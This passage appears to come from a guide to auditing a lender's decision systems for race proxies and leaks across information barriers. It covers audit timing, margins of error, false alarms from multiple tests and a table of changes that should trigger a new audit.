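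An auditor who sees data from both sides of the barrier is above the wall. If the auditor tells the modelling team that a postcode feature works as a proxy for race, information crosses the barrier, even if telling them is the right thing to do. The lender should therefore record who receives the findings and what the recipients change as a result.

An employer that rents a language model also needs its supplier's cooperation. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to set terms for testing, model updates and audit rights in their contracts. The amended AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to give providers of high-risk systems the information and technical access they need to comply. It exempts some open-source components.

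How often to audit depends on the test. Random-value tests can run before every release, because an auditor can create as many files as needed. Comparisons between groups have to wait for real decisions. A lender that decides 1,000 applications per group each year, and approves half, can measure the yearly gap in approval rates to within about 4.4 percentage points. A quarterly comparison would have a margin of error of about 8.8 points and could easily raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

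Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor checks 20 interfaces that have no leaks, using independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The auditor should decide in advance what result would count as a failure and repeat any failed test on new data.

Some changes should prompt a new audit without waiting for the next scheduled one.

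| Change | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|
| Retrained model with the same inputs | Random values and paired files, then a group comparison once there are enough decisions |
| New feature, outside score or data source | Map, probe and paired files |
| New language model, prompt or agent tool | Map, random values and paired files |
| System migration or new permissions | Map and random values |
| Staff moving between the two sides | Map |
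| Cut-off moved after a report on race | Map and group comparison |
| Unexplained change in the approval gap | All six |

A retrained model belongs on the list even if its inputs are the same, because new weights can turn a harmless combination of inputs into a proxy. A system migration also belongs there because access rules may change temporarily, as Virtu said happened in its case.
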